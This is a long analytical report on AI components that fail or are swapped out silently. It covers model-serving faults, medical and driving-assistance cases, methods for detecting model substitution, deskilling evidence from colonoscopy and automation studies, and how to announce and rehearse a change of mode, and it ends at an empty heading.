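| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers |
| A wrong setting made unlikely words or characters too probable | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Inconsistent quality |

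The routing fault came closest to a silent dropout. It first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September the company was still adding models to its list of those affected.

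Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores held up. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. With 0.8% of answers misrouted, a 20-point drop in their scores would have lowered the average by only 0.16 points.

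The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. In an extreme case, eight of 1,000 equally long conversations could be degraded from beginning to end and the rest unaffected, and the average would still be 0.8%.

The compiler fault had been present for months. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a different problem, and it happened to hide the compiler fault too. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause of the other problem. The repair created a new danger, as it did in Hong Kong, where a contractor introduced a fault while correcting the data sent to a standby computer.

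*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another such case, at Anthropic in 2026. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the program delete it again at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic fixed it after 15 days.

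These are the company's own accounts, and no outsider has checked the figures. None of the faults is known to have injured anyone.

### Cases in medicine and transport

In the most serious medical case, which may not have involved AI, heart-monitoring software from a Philips subsidiary failed to route some events for review between July 2022 and July 2024 because a step in the analysis was disabled. The FDA's recall record lists the cause as "use error" and doesn't specify whether the disabled step used a learned model. According to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025), some of the events met the criteria for alerting the patient's doctor, but no alert went out. Doctors could have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

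Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* states that the FDA received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem. These reports don't prove that an earlier alert would have prevented the harm. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category, and its *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* directs clinicians to a list of patients whose recordings may need reprocessing.

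The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a clearer link to AI. FSD is a driver assistance system that monitors the road using only cameras. Tesla added software to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, including one death. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026, so its concerns are still preliminary.

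Conventional vehicle automation can fail in a similar way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V084* (2026) describes International Motors trucks whose adaptive cruise control doesn't apply the main brakes, so stopping distance can increase without warning.

Public records of silent AI dropouts in medicine, transport and industry are too thin to support an estimate of how often they happen. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied recalls among 903 AI-enabled medical devices and found that devices missing information about their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. But a recall happens only if somebody notices the problem, and the Philips record shows that even then outsiders may not be able to tell whether AI was involved.

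### Detecting a dropout from inside the system

Engineers can make a component send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, a monitor raises an alarm. This method uses few resources and quickly catches a crash or a broken connection, but it only shows that the component is running. Claude's servers answered throughout the 2025 faults, so their heartbeats would have looked normal. Heartbeats from Zurich's main radar computer would have looked normal too.

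Test inputs with known answers provide a more thorough check. The hospital could regularly insert a recording of a dangerous rhythm, clearly marked as a test so that nobody mistakes it for a real patient's, and check that an alert reaches the clinician's screen. Even a working AI misses one in ten of these rhythms, so a single miss is weak evidence of a failure, but a working AI would miss three independent tests in a row only once in 1,000 sets of three.

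Intermittent faults take many more tests to detect. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, engineers need about 370 independent tests for a 95% chance that at least one reaches it, and they must still recognise the bad answer. Testing before release would not have caught a fault that depended on how live traffic reached the servers. Anthropic has therefore promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use.

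A source label on every output is often the simplest safeguard. It can give the model and version, the time of the input data, and whether the answer is a default or came from a fallback. A label would expose all four substitutions in the hospital example if the program making each substitution records it. But a misrouted Claude answer could be correctly labeled "Sonnet 4" and still come from the wrong type of server, so the label would also need to include the server's configuration.

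Counting inputs and outputs helps where labels can't because there is no output to label, as with the heart events that never reached a reviewer. If 10,000 recordings enter the software and only 9,700 come out with an analysis, 300 are missing, whatever the reason.

Engineers can also compare recent outputs with earlier ones. A sudden run of zeros is easy to spot, but a switch to a smaller model may shift the scores only slightly. *Evaluation Blindness* warns that monitoring error rates will not catch such changes, because each request still succeeds. It estimates that detection takes between 24 hours and several weeks. Changes in the patients can also shift the scores, so a difference is only a reason to investigate.

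### Detecting a substitution from outside

A hospital that buys access to someone else's model may see only the model's answers. Cai and colleagues replaced models with cheaper versions that store their numbers less precisely, a technique called quantization, and tested whether the answers alone revealed the change.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the original's text from the cheaper version's | About 50% correct, no better than guessing |
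| Ask the model what it is | It usually gives its family name, but gets details such as its size or precision right less than 5% of the time |
| Compare scores on standard exams | Usually too close to tell apart, for example 78.2% and 77.8% on one exam for a Llama 3 model |
| Compare the statistical pattern of many answers | Detects some full substitutions of larger models, but falls to chance when only 20% of requests go to the substitute |

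The last result matters for silent dropout because a fault may affect only some requests, as happened at Anthropic. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The models in the study are old, and newer tests may do better. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for instance, tries to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, using 16 models from ten families.

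A model's log probabilities give a stronger signal. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to build a very cheap test:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities, and repeat the request several times, because they vary slightly even when nothing has changed.
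3. Average the log probability of each token.
4. Compare the averages from two periods, and calculate how often random shuffling of the data would give at least as large a difference.

The measure of difference is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of tokens observed and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods. In controlled tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, this method beat both a mathematics exam and a comparison of full answers. Running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, against $332 and $146 for the alternatives.

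A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run hourly, would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats test design as a balance between false alarms, missed changes and cost. For live services, Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, and two replied that they could not share details.

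The method works only if the provider returns log probabilities, and 23% of the services reachable through a large marketplace did. It also can't distinguish a new model from a harmless change of hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids log probabilities by regularly sending a fixed set of ordinary prompts and checking the replies for changes.

Cai and colleagues think secure hardware offers the strongest protection. A sealed area of the processor can prove which software and model are running. In their test, this reduced total output by less than 3% with the server handling 64 requests at once, but increased the time to the first token by 16%. The provider has to install the hardware, and it can't prove that the answer reached the operator.

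The study assumes the provider may be trying to hide the change. The maker of a car or a hospital monitor can read its own logs, so it has much less excuse for not knowing when its model has dropped out.

### Should a substitution be seamless?

Engineers have good reasons to hide a substitution. One is to keep a service running. During the Cloudflare outage, the company moved two services back to its old traffic software because wrong bot scores did less damage than error pages. Another is to spare operators' limited attention. If the hospital's model times out on one recording in 1,000, the average risk when there is no alert barely changes, and an alarm each time would be a nuisance. The software could instead analyse the recording again a second later.

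The operator needs to know that the AI is off if that would change what they should do. Suppose the clinician can check a recording by hand and the check always finds a dangerous rhythm if there is one. Checking a recording that has no alert is worthwhile if the risk of a dangerous rhythm multiplied by the harm of missing it is greater than the burden of the check. With the AI on, a miss must be at least 940 times as bad as a check, but with the AI off, 100 times is enough. Between those values, the clinician should check only when the AI is off, so they need to know whether it is. Below 100 times, checking is never worthwhile, and above 940 times, the clinician should check every recording whether the AI is on or off.

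Chauvin and colleagues go further and want providers to disclose every systematic change that affects the output, since it could matter to some user. That rule is reasonable for a published log, which interrupts nobody, but poor for a dashboard, where a warning takes the driver's attention off the road.

People may not act on a change even when they are told about it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code and announced the change inside the program. After complaints, it added clearer notices, but most users kept the lower setting. They may have preferred faster answers or ignored the notices. Anthropic eventually restored the higher default.

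Quieter warnings have risks too. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that NHTSA is examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned FSD's degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. How to announce a mode change is a separate design problem, but an engineer who wants the change to be silent should first have to show that the substitute performs about as well. If the hospital's fixed rules catch 70% of dangerous rhythms instead of 90%, with the same false alarm rate, the risk of a dangerous rhythm when there is no alert triples to about 0.3%, and the clinician loses most of the reason to trust a quiet screen.

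## Can people still do the work after relying on AI?

The hospital calculation assumed that a clinician who checks a heart recording by hand never misses a dangerous rhythm. That is optimistic even for someone who reads recordings all day, and more so for someone who has left most of them to the AI for two years.

### Three effects that look alike

People may do badly when AI help ends because they had stopped checking the AI's work, which psychologists call complacency. They may also have lost track of the current situation, such as how a patient's heart rhythm has changed since the morning. Or they may have lost some of their skill, which researchers call deskilling.

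| Effect | How quickly it can appear | What restores performance |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Within one session of reliable automation | Knowing that the automation is off, and checking again |
| Loss of situational knowledge | Within minutes of no longer following events | Time to catch up, perhaps the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators took |
| Skill loss | Probably months or years for well-practised work | Practice |

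These times are approximate, and no study cited here measured complacency, missing knowledge and lost skill in the same people. A test could separate the three effects by removing one at a time. Suppose clinicians found 90% of dangerous rhythms before the AI arrived. Two years later, the AI stops working without alerting them, and they find 40%. In a second test, they know it is off and find 70%. In a third, they also have time to read each patient's history, and they find 80%. Complacency then explains 30 points of the 50-point fall, and missing knowledge explains 10. The last 10 points could be lost skill, but they could also come from harder cases or less effort.

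People's effort can fall very soon after they start relying on AI. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people, none of them chosen for professional expertise. In the first trial, some participants had AI help with 12 fraction problems and then lost it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems than people who had never had help, and skipped more. People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, so a drop in performance after AI help ends isn't proof of lost skill. Part of the gap may also come from participants who couldn't do fractions to begin with but used the AI to pass the entry check, a flaw the second trial was designed to address.

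### What 18 automation experiments found

The standard evidence on what happens when automation fails is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The four stages of automation were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or reached a later one.

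Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each one and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Three systems make three pairs. If the more automated system did better in two of them and worse in the third, τ is 1/3. A value of 1 means that the more automated system did better in every pair, and −1 means that it did worse in every pair.

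| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped in routine work and hurt after a breakdown. The trade-off was larger in six experiments where the added automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The averages in those experiments were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although apparently only two of the six had measured performance after a breakdown. The FAA's SMART tool moves into choosing an action when it recommends a route, but not when it only shows where the storms are.

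A τ of −0.34 shows the direction and consistency of the effect, but not how much worse people did. Most participants were students who had only recently learned the task and had no long-established skill to lose, so their trouble after a breakdown probably came from complacency and losing track of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and although their results fitted the general pattern, three are too few to establish that it holds for experts.

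### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The tool was active on some days and off on others because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial. The study compared examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations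 at each centre after the change, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool.

| | Before AI | After AI, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

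The doctors could see that the AI was off, and each patient was new to them, so neither simple complacency nor lost situational knowledge explains the result well. The remaining explanations are lost skill, reduced effort, changed habits or some difference between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen while a detection tool was running. A doctor who has learned to wait for the tool's marks may keep searching less when the tool is off.

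### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

A before-and-after study measures

observed change = effect of the AI + effect of everything else that changed.

All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no similar centres without it. If such centres had also dropped by four points that winter, the AI could account for only two points of the six-point drop.

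Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggested that the extra workload might have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

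Differences in age probably don't explain the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the older group's share would have had to shrink by about 29 percentage points to lower the rate by six points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The fall in the rate also remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex. But the reason for the examination was not recorded for 37% of patients, so no adjustment could fully account for differences in why patients were examined.

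*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It also argues that genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the other measures, which did not fall significantly. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, much like the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

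The results from the days with AI fit the deskilling explanation less well. On those days the detection rate was 25.3% in 734 patients, below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative improvement of about 20%, which would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to it also makes doctors perform worse in the comparison group. But a heavier workload or different patients would have lowered detection on days with and without AI, and that explanation fits the data at least as well.

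Some critics accept the finding but dispute what it means. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to work the AI doesn't do, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to them and other critics, called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

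*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a suitable design in which every team eventually gets the AI, but in a random order. At any time, the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it.

### Studies that took the AI away

A Norwegian trial came closer to a direct test by removing the AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. This trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

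| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed than at the start. But the experienced doctors' results are also consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large in relative terms as the Polish one. They also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had another year or more of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

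Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors in their own study had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would suggest that AI affects doctors' habits more than their skill, although the Norwegian doctors may also have regained lost skill by practicing without AI throughout the last phase.

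A larger Japanese study is also reassuring. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients of 53 doctors. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But the study did not assign patients at random. Henry and East objected in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that doctors found more invasive cancers without the AI than with it, and they suspect that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that growths averaging 2 cm are hard to miss, so the patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. If so, the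 matching was imperfect, which also makes the reassuring result less certain.

The effects of longer absences from a task look more like true skill loss. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied for more than ten years on an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In radiation oncology, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that manual planning skills had declined among staff who used an AI planning tool. This finding comes from asking "a couple of dosimetrists", the specialists who plan radiation doses, to make a plan from scratch, which is too informal a test to show how large the decline was.

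In medicine, the evidence for lasting skill loss is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one.

### When AI teaches

AI can also build skill. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot, and some of them saw an expert's path drawn on the screen. That group still did better in three test sessions without guidance, and it was ahead on six key measures at the final test.

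The type of help seems to matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice but worse afterwards than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. In a randomised trial of 52 software engineers that Lenharo reports, those who used an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50% on a quiz about it, against 67% for the others. The quiz tested what the engineers should have learned from the task, not skills they already had. But a person who never learned the work can't take it over as a fallback, any more than one who has lost the skill.

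Working without AI probably restores some lost performance, as practice does for other skills, but none of the colonoscopy studies followed the same doctors through a clear decline and a recovery.

### Rating a human fallback

Designers who make a person the fallback need to estimate how well that person will do. The easiest figure to find usually comes from before the AI was in use, or from a study of people who never used it, so it may be too high for someone who has relied on the AI.

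Suppose the hospital's clinicians found 85% of dangerous rhythms before they had the AI. If reliance lowered their detection by the same proportion as in Poland, about 21%, they would now find 67%, and would miss 33 of every 100 dangerous recordings instead of 15. Their detection may not have fallen at all, as may have been the case in Norway, but a safety case that still uses the 85% figure assumes that there was no fall.

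Slower work can do as much damage as less accurate work. In the earlier example of air traffic planners working without SMART, two people who needed six minutes for each route change fell behind by 10 changes an hour. If they were out of practice and needed eight minutes, they would fall behind by 15.

The obvious remedy is to measure people who currently use the AI, but routine records are a slow way to do it. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of *d* in a rate near *p*, each period needs roughly

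*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

cases. For a fall as large as the Polish one, that is about 840 examinations before and 840 after. A doctor who does 100 unassisted examinations a quarter would need about two years for each half of the comparison.

Testing clinicians on a fixed set of recordings with known answers is faster and removes differences between patients. But clinicians who know they are being tested will look carefully, so the test measures their skill without the effect of complacency and will overstate how well they would do in a silent dropout. The hospital would also have to repeat the test as staff who learned the work by hand retire.

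Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping operators involved in choosing actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. The hospital could do this by having clinicians enter their own reading before they see the AI's score. Doing this for every recording would use up most of the time the AI saves, but doing it for a random one in 20 would take much less time and give the hospital a running record of how well its clinicians read without help.

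## How should a change of mode be announced and rehearsed?

A clinician who can read heart recordings without help will do so only if they know the AI has stopped. Designers disagree about which mode changes to announce. Some want the system to show every change, because nobody can foresee which ones will matter. Others would announce a change only if it alters the operator's task, because people come to ignore frequent notices.

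There is good evidence that alarms can overload people. In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues reported that patient monitors in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. About 187 alarms per bed per day were audible, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms that the team checked were false. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. Edwards and Lee interviewed 12 retired air traffic controllers from California for a NASA study, *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*. One complained that conflict alerts went off so constantly in busy airspace that "you tend to tune it out".

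Staff could also start to ignore notices about software. Suppose the hospital receives 40 heart recordings an hour, and the AI times out on one in 1,000 but succeeds at the second attempt. Announcing every timeout would produce about 350 notices a year that require no action. If the AI also fails completely twice a year, staff could easily dismiss those two notices with the rest.

However, a rule that covers only changes to the operator's task would miss some important losses. The Zurich controllers had to keep aircraft apart in the same way whether or not the visual conflict alert was working, so a strict version of the rule would have let technicians disconnect the alert without telling them. A better rule would also cover the loss of any protection that operators may rely on, and any change that makes a normal action dangerous, as on Air France 447. Lesser changes can go in a log or on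 a status display. Designers still have to find out what operators rely on, because their own guesses may be wrong.

### What a useful notice says

A notice should tell the operator what has stopped, what still works, what to do now and how the system will show that it is back to normal. The table compares two notices for the loss of the hospital's AI alerts.

| | Poor notice | Good notice |
|---|---|---|
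| What has stopped | "AI module degraded (code 417)." | "AI heart alerts are off. Recordings since 14:00 may be unchecked." |
| What still works | "Some features may be limited." | "Alarms for very fast or slow heart rates still work." |
| What to do now | Nothing | "Read every recording yourself, starting with the ten listed below. Call 2210 for a second reader." |
| How normal operation will return | Nothing | "This box will turn green and ask you to confirm when AI alerts are back." |

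The poor notice is accurate, but a clinician could read it and carry on as before.

The good notice depends on some preparation. Suppose the software tests itself every 15 minutes, and the test succeeds at 14:00 but fails at 14:15. The AI could have stopped at any time in between, so up to ten recordings may have gone through without a proper analysis. A notice that counted from 14:15 would omit them. If each recording takes three minutes to read, 40 recordings an hour create two hours of work every hour, so the second reader is necessary.

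A driver doesn't have time to read this much text. The good notice is about 50 words long and takes around 12 seconds to read. A car at 130 km/h travels more than 400 m in that time. The car should show only the instruction to steer, with a sound or vibration, and give the explanation once the driver is in control.

### When to interrupt

If a loss is not urgent, the notice can wait for a convenient moment. In *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed systems that take on more or less of the work as conditions change. They found that these systems are more effective when they follow the same etiquette as human crew members. A considerate colleague, for example, would let a controller finish a radio call before mentioning a fault that can wait a minute. They found little guidance for designers on how to build systems that follow this etiquette.

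In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a design concept for air traffic control, the automation times reports of its own decline to suit the situation, but designers fix the level of detail in advance so that controllers know what to expect. This could prevent stressful last-second handovers if the automation can detect that it is getting into difficulty, which a model that is confidently wrong cannot do.

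Designers also have to decide when to announce that a function is back. If the hospital's AI drops out and recovers six times in an hour, announcing every change would produce 12 notices. The software could instead announce the first loss immediately and the return only after the AI has worked for ten minutes without a break. The clinician would then get two notices, but would have to read a few recordings that the AI could have checked.

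### Evidence on mode displays

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers published since 2011. Most of the displays in these papers used words or icons on a screen, with no common vocabulary for the modes. Aircraft displays still usually label each mode with a code of three or four letters. A modern cockpit may have as many as 20 modes, and pilots have to remember what each code means for the flight.

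A visual label can keep the mode's name on the screen, but operators miss it when they are looking elsewhere. Making it more conspicuous can backfire in a crowded cockpit, where every extra signal competes with the others. People can hear a sound while looking away, but sounds work less well in noisy surroundings, and pilots in one study rejected them as the main signal. Drivers can feel a vibration without taking their eyes off the road, but it is imprecise and can quickly become annoying. In one study, signals through the steering wheel made drivers' responses worse. In another, a sound combined with a dashboard symbol was still not enough to make the mode clear.

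An older experiment, from 1999, gives stronger support for vibration. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested how well pilots in a simulator detected unexpected mode changes from visual signals, vibrations or both. Pilots detected more of the changes and responded sooner when the signal included vibration, and they did no worse on their other visual tasks. But a pilot who feels a vibration still has to work out what the new mode does.

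Drivers can have trouble with that step even when they are looking at the right symbol. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with lane centring, after teaching half of them what the dashboard symbols meant. Most of those without the training struggled to recognise when lane centring was inactive. The training helped, but even trained participants often couldn't explain why the function had stopped. Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 analysis found no measurable benefit from displays during takeovers, but it assessed how well people drove afterwards, not whether they knew which mode the car was in.

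Dönmez Özkan and colleagues' review found no direct way of measuring mode awareness. Most of the studies it covered used simulators or laboratories, and it found only one long study in everyday conditions, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. So it is hard to say whether a signal that helps people for an hour will still help after a year, or whether they will have switched it off. One suggestion in the review is to give cars fewer modes, which would also leave less to announce.

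### Graceful degradation in air traffic control

Some measures work without a display. A system degrades gracefully if it responds to a failure by doing less instead of shutting down completely. Edwards and Lee's *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations* reviewed earlier research on graceful degradation and found that it concentrated on technical faults and included little on how people keep a weakened system working.

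Their interviews with the retired controllers were meant to fill that gap. The controllers, who had an average of 27 years' experience, described failures they had dealt with and then imagined handling 20 aircraft under four conditions: a normal day, the loss of the text link to pilots, a thunderstorm, and the storm and lost link together. They said that two problems together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. A drill that rehearses only one failure at a time may therefore make a fallback look safer than it is.

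Controllers coped best with expected events that built up slowly. Equipment failures are usually sudden and unexpected, which leaves no time to plan. A briefing can prepare controllers for a planned outage, although it can't make a failure gradual. One facility told its controllers each morning what to expect that day, and they worked more cautiously in advance to keep their workload low. Such a briefing has to list each lost function, which the Zurich briefing did not do.

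After a serious equipment failure, controllers first made sure that all aircraft were separated and then moved them out of the sector as quickly as possible. After a partial failure, they left more space between aircraft. The extra time this gives controllers is the added distance divided by the closing speed. Zurich's fallback rule added two miles, which would give four more minutes if one aircraft were catching up with another at 30 knots. The aircraft that collided near Überlingen were closing at 710 knots, so two miles would have given ten more seconds. In constrained airspace, the controllers in the interviews preferred to separate aircraft by altitude because this needed the least monitoring.

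Wider margins also reduce capacity. On a single route flown at 450 knots, spacing of five miles allows 90 aircraft an hour and spacing of ten miles allows 45. The thesis *Toward a graceful degradation of air traffic management systems* models failures of communication, navigation and surveillance, and also uses wider spacing as the response. Edwards and Lee warn that future systems may fill the airspace so fully that controllers have no room to widen the spacing. An AI planner that uses the airspace more efficiently could therefore make its own failure harder to handle.

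Edwards and Lee also describe "functional failure", in which a tool is running but circumstances prevent it from doing its job. A heartbeat signal would look normal. Controllers may then be handling a traffic level set on the assumption that the tool works, and nobody starts the contingency plan because nothing has officially failed. This is a good reason to let staff declare a tool unusable themselves. Even then, the plan may not help much, since the controllers reported that written plans often did not match the actual situation.

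Before returning to normal operation, staff should confirm that the function works all the way to the person who uses it, as the Welsh railway did with its test train. The hospital could do this with one of its marked test recordings. Staff should also finish reading the recordings that arrived during the outage.

### Working without the AI on purpose

The controllers had refresher training before each rainy season, but one said that the timing came back only once they dealt with real weather. They had learned most of their strategies on the job, so newer colleagues knew fewer. Users of an AI that fails once every few years will get almost no experience of working without it unless they schedule time to do so.

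The hospital's clinicians could keep up their skills by reading one recording in 20 unaided, but only a drill in which everyone works without the AI would show whether the team can handle the workload. The drill puts patients at some risk. Suppose it covers 1,000 recordings, ten of them dangerous, and the clinicians find 67% of the dangerous ones on their own. They would miss about three, whereas the AI would have missed one. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the AI running but hiding its alerts until the clinician has entered a reading. If the clinicians' misses are independent of the AI's, both would miss a dangerous recording only about once in every three drills. The alerts must still appear soon enough for patients to get treatment in time.

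An announced drill does not test whether staff would notice a silent dropout. To test that, the hospital would have to withdraw the AI without warning, which it should do only in a simulation. Drills can also go wrong, as the 2019 collision in Hong Kong showed.

### Which measures have researchers tested?

| Measure | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adding vibration to a visual signal | Simulator experiments, with mixed results | Whether it still helps after months of use |
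| Teaching drivers the symbols | An experiment with videos | Whether they would act correctly on the road |
| Interrupting operators less often | Alarm studies in hospitals and laboratories | Few of the alarms concerned a change of mode |
| A notice with all four elements | Mostly expert judgement, supported by accident reports | A comparison with a shorter notice |
| Briefings and wider margins | Controllers' experience | A comparison with teams that did not use them |
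| Scheduled work without the AI | Mostly expert judgement | How often to do it |

Edwards and Lee's interviews are useful for finding out what experienced people do, but they can't show how well it works, because the 12 controllers were volunteers who were recalling past events or imagining new ones. Still, a briefing takes so little effort that a lack of testing is no reason to drop it.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. The hospital could show the poor notice to half of its clinicians in a simulator and the good notice to the other half, then count how many in each group started reading every recording. If the good notice raised that share from 50% to 80%, a test with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

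### What the rules require

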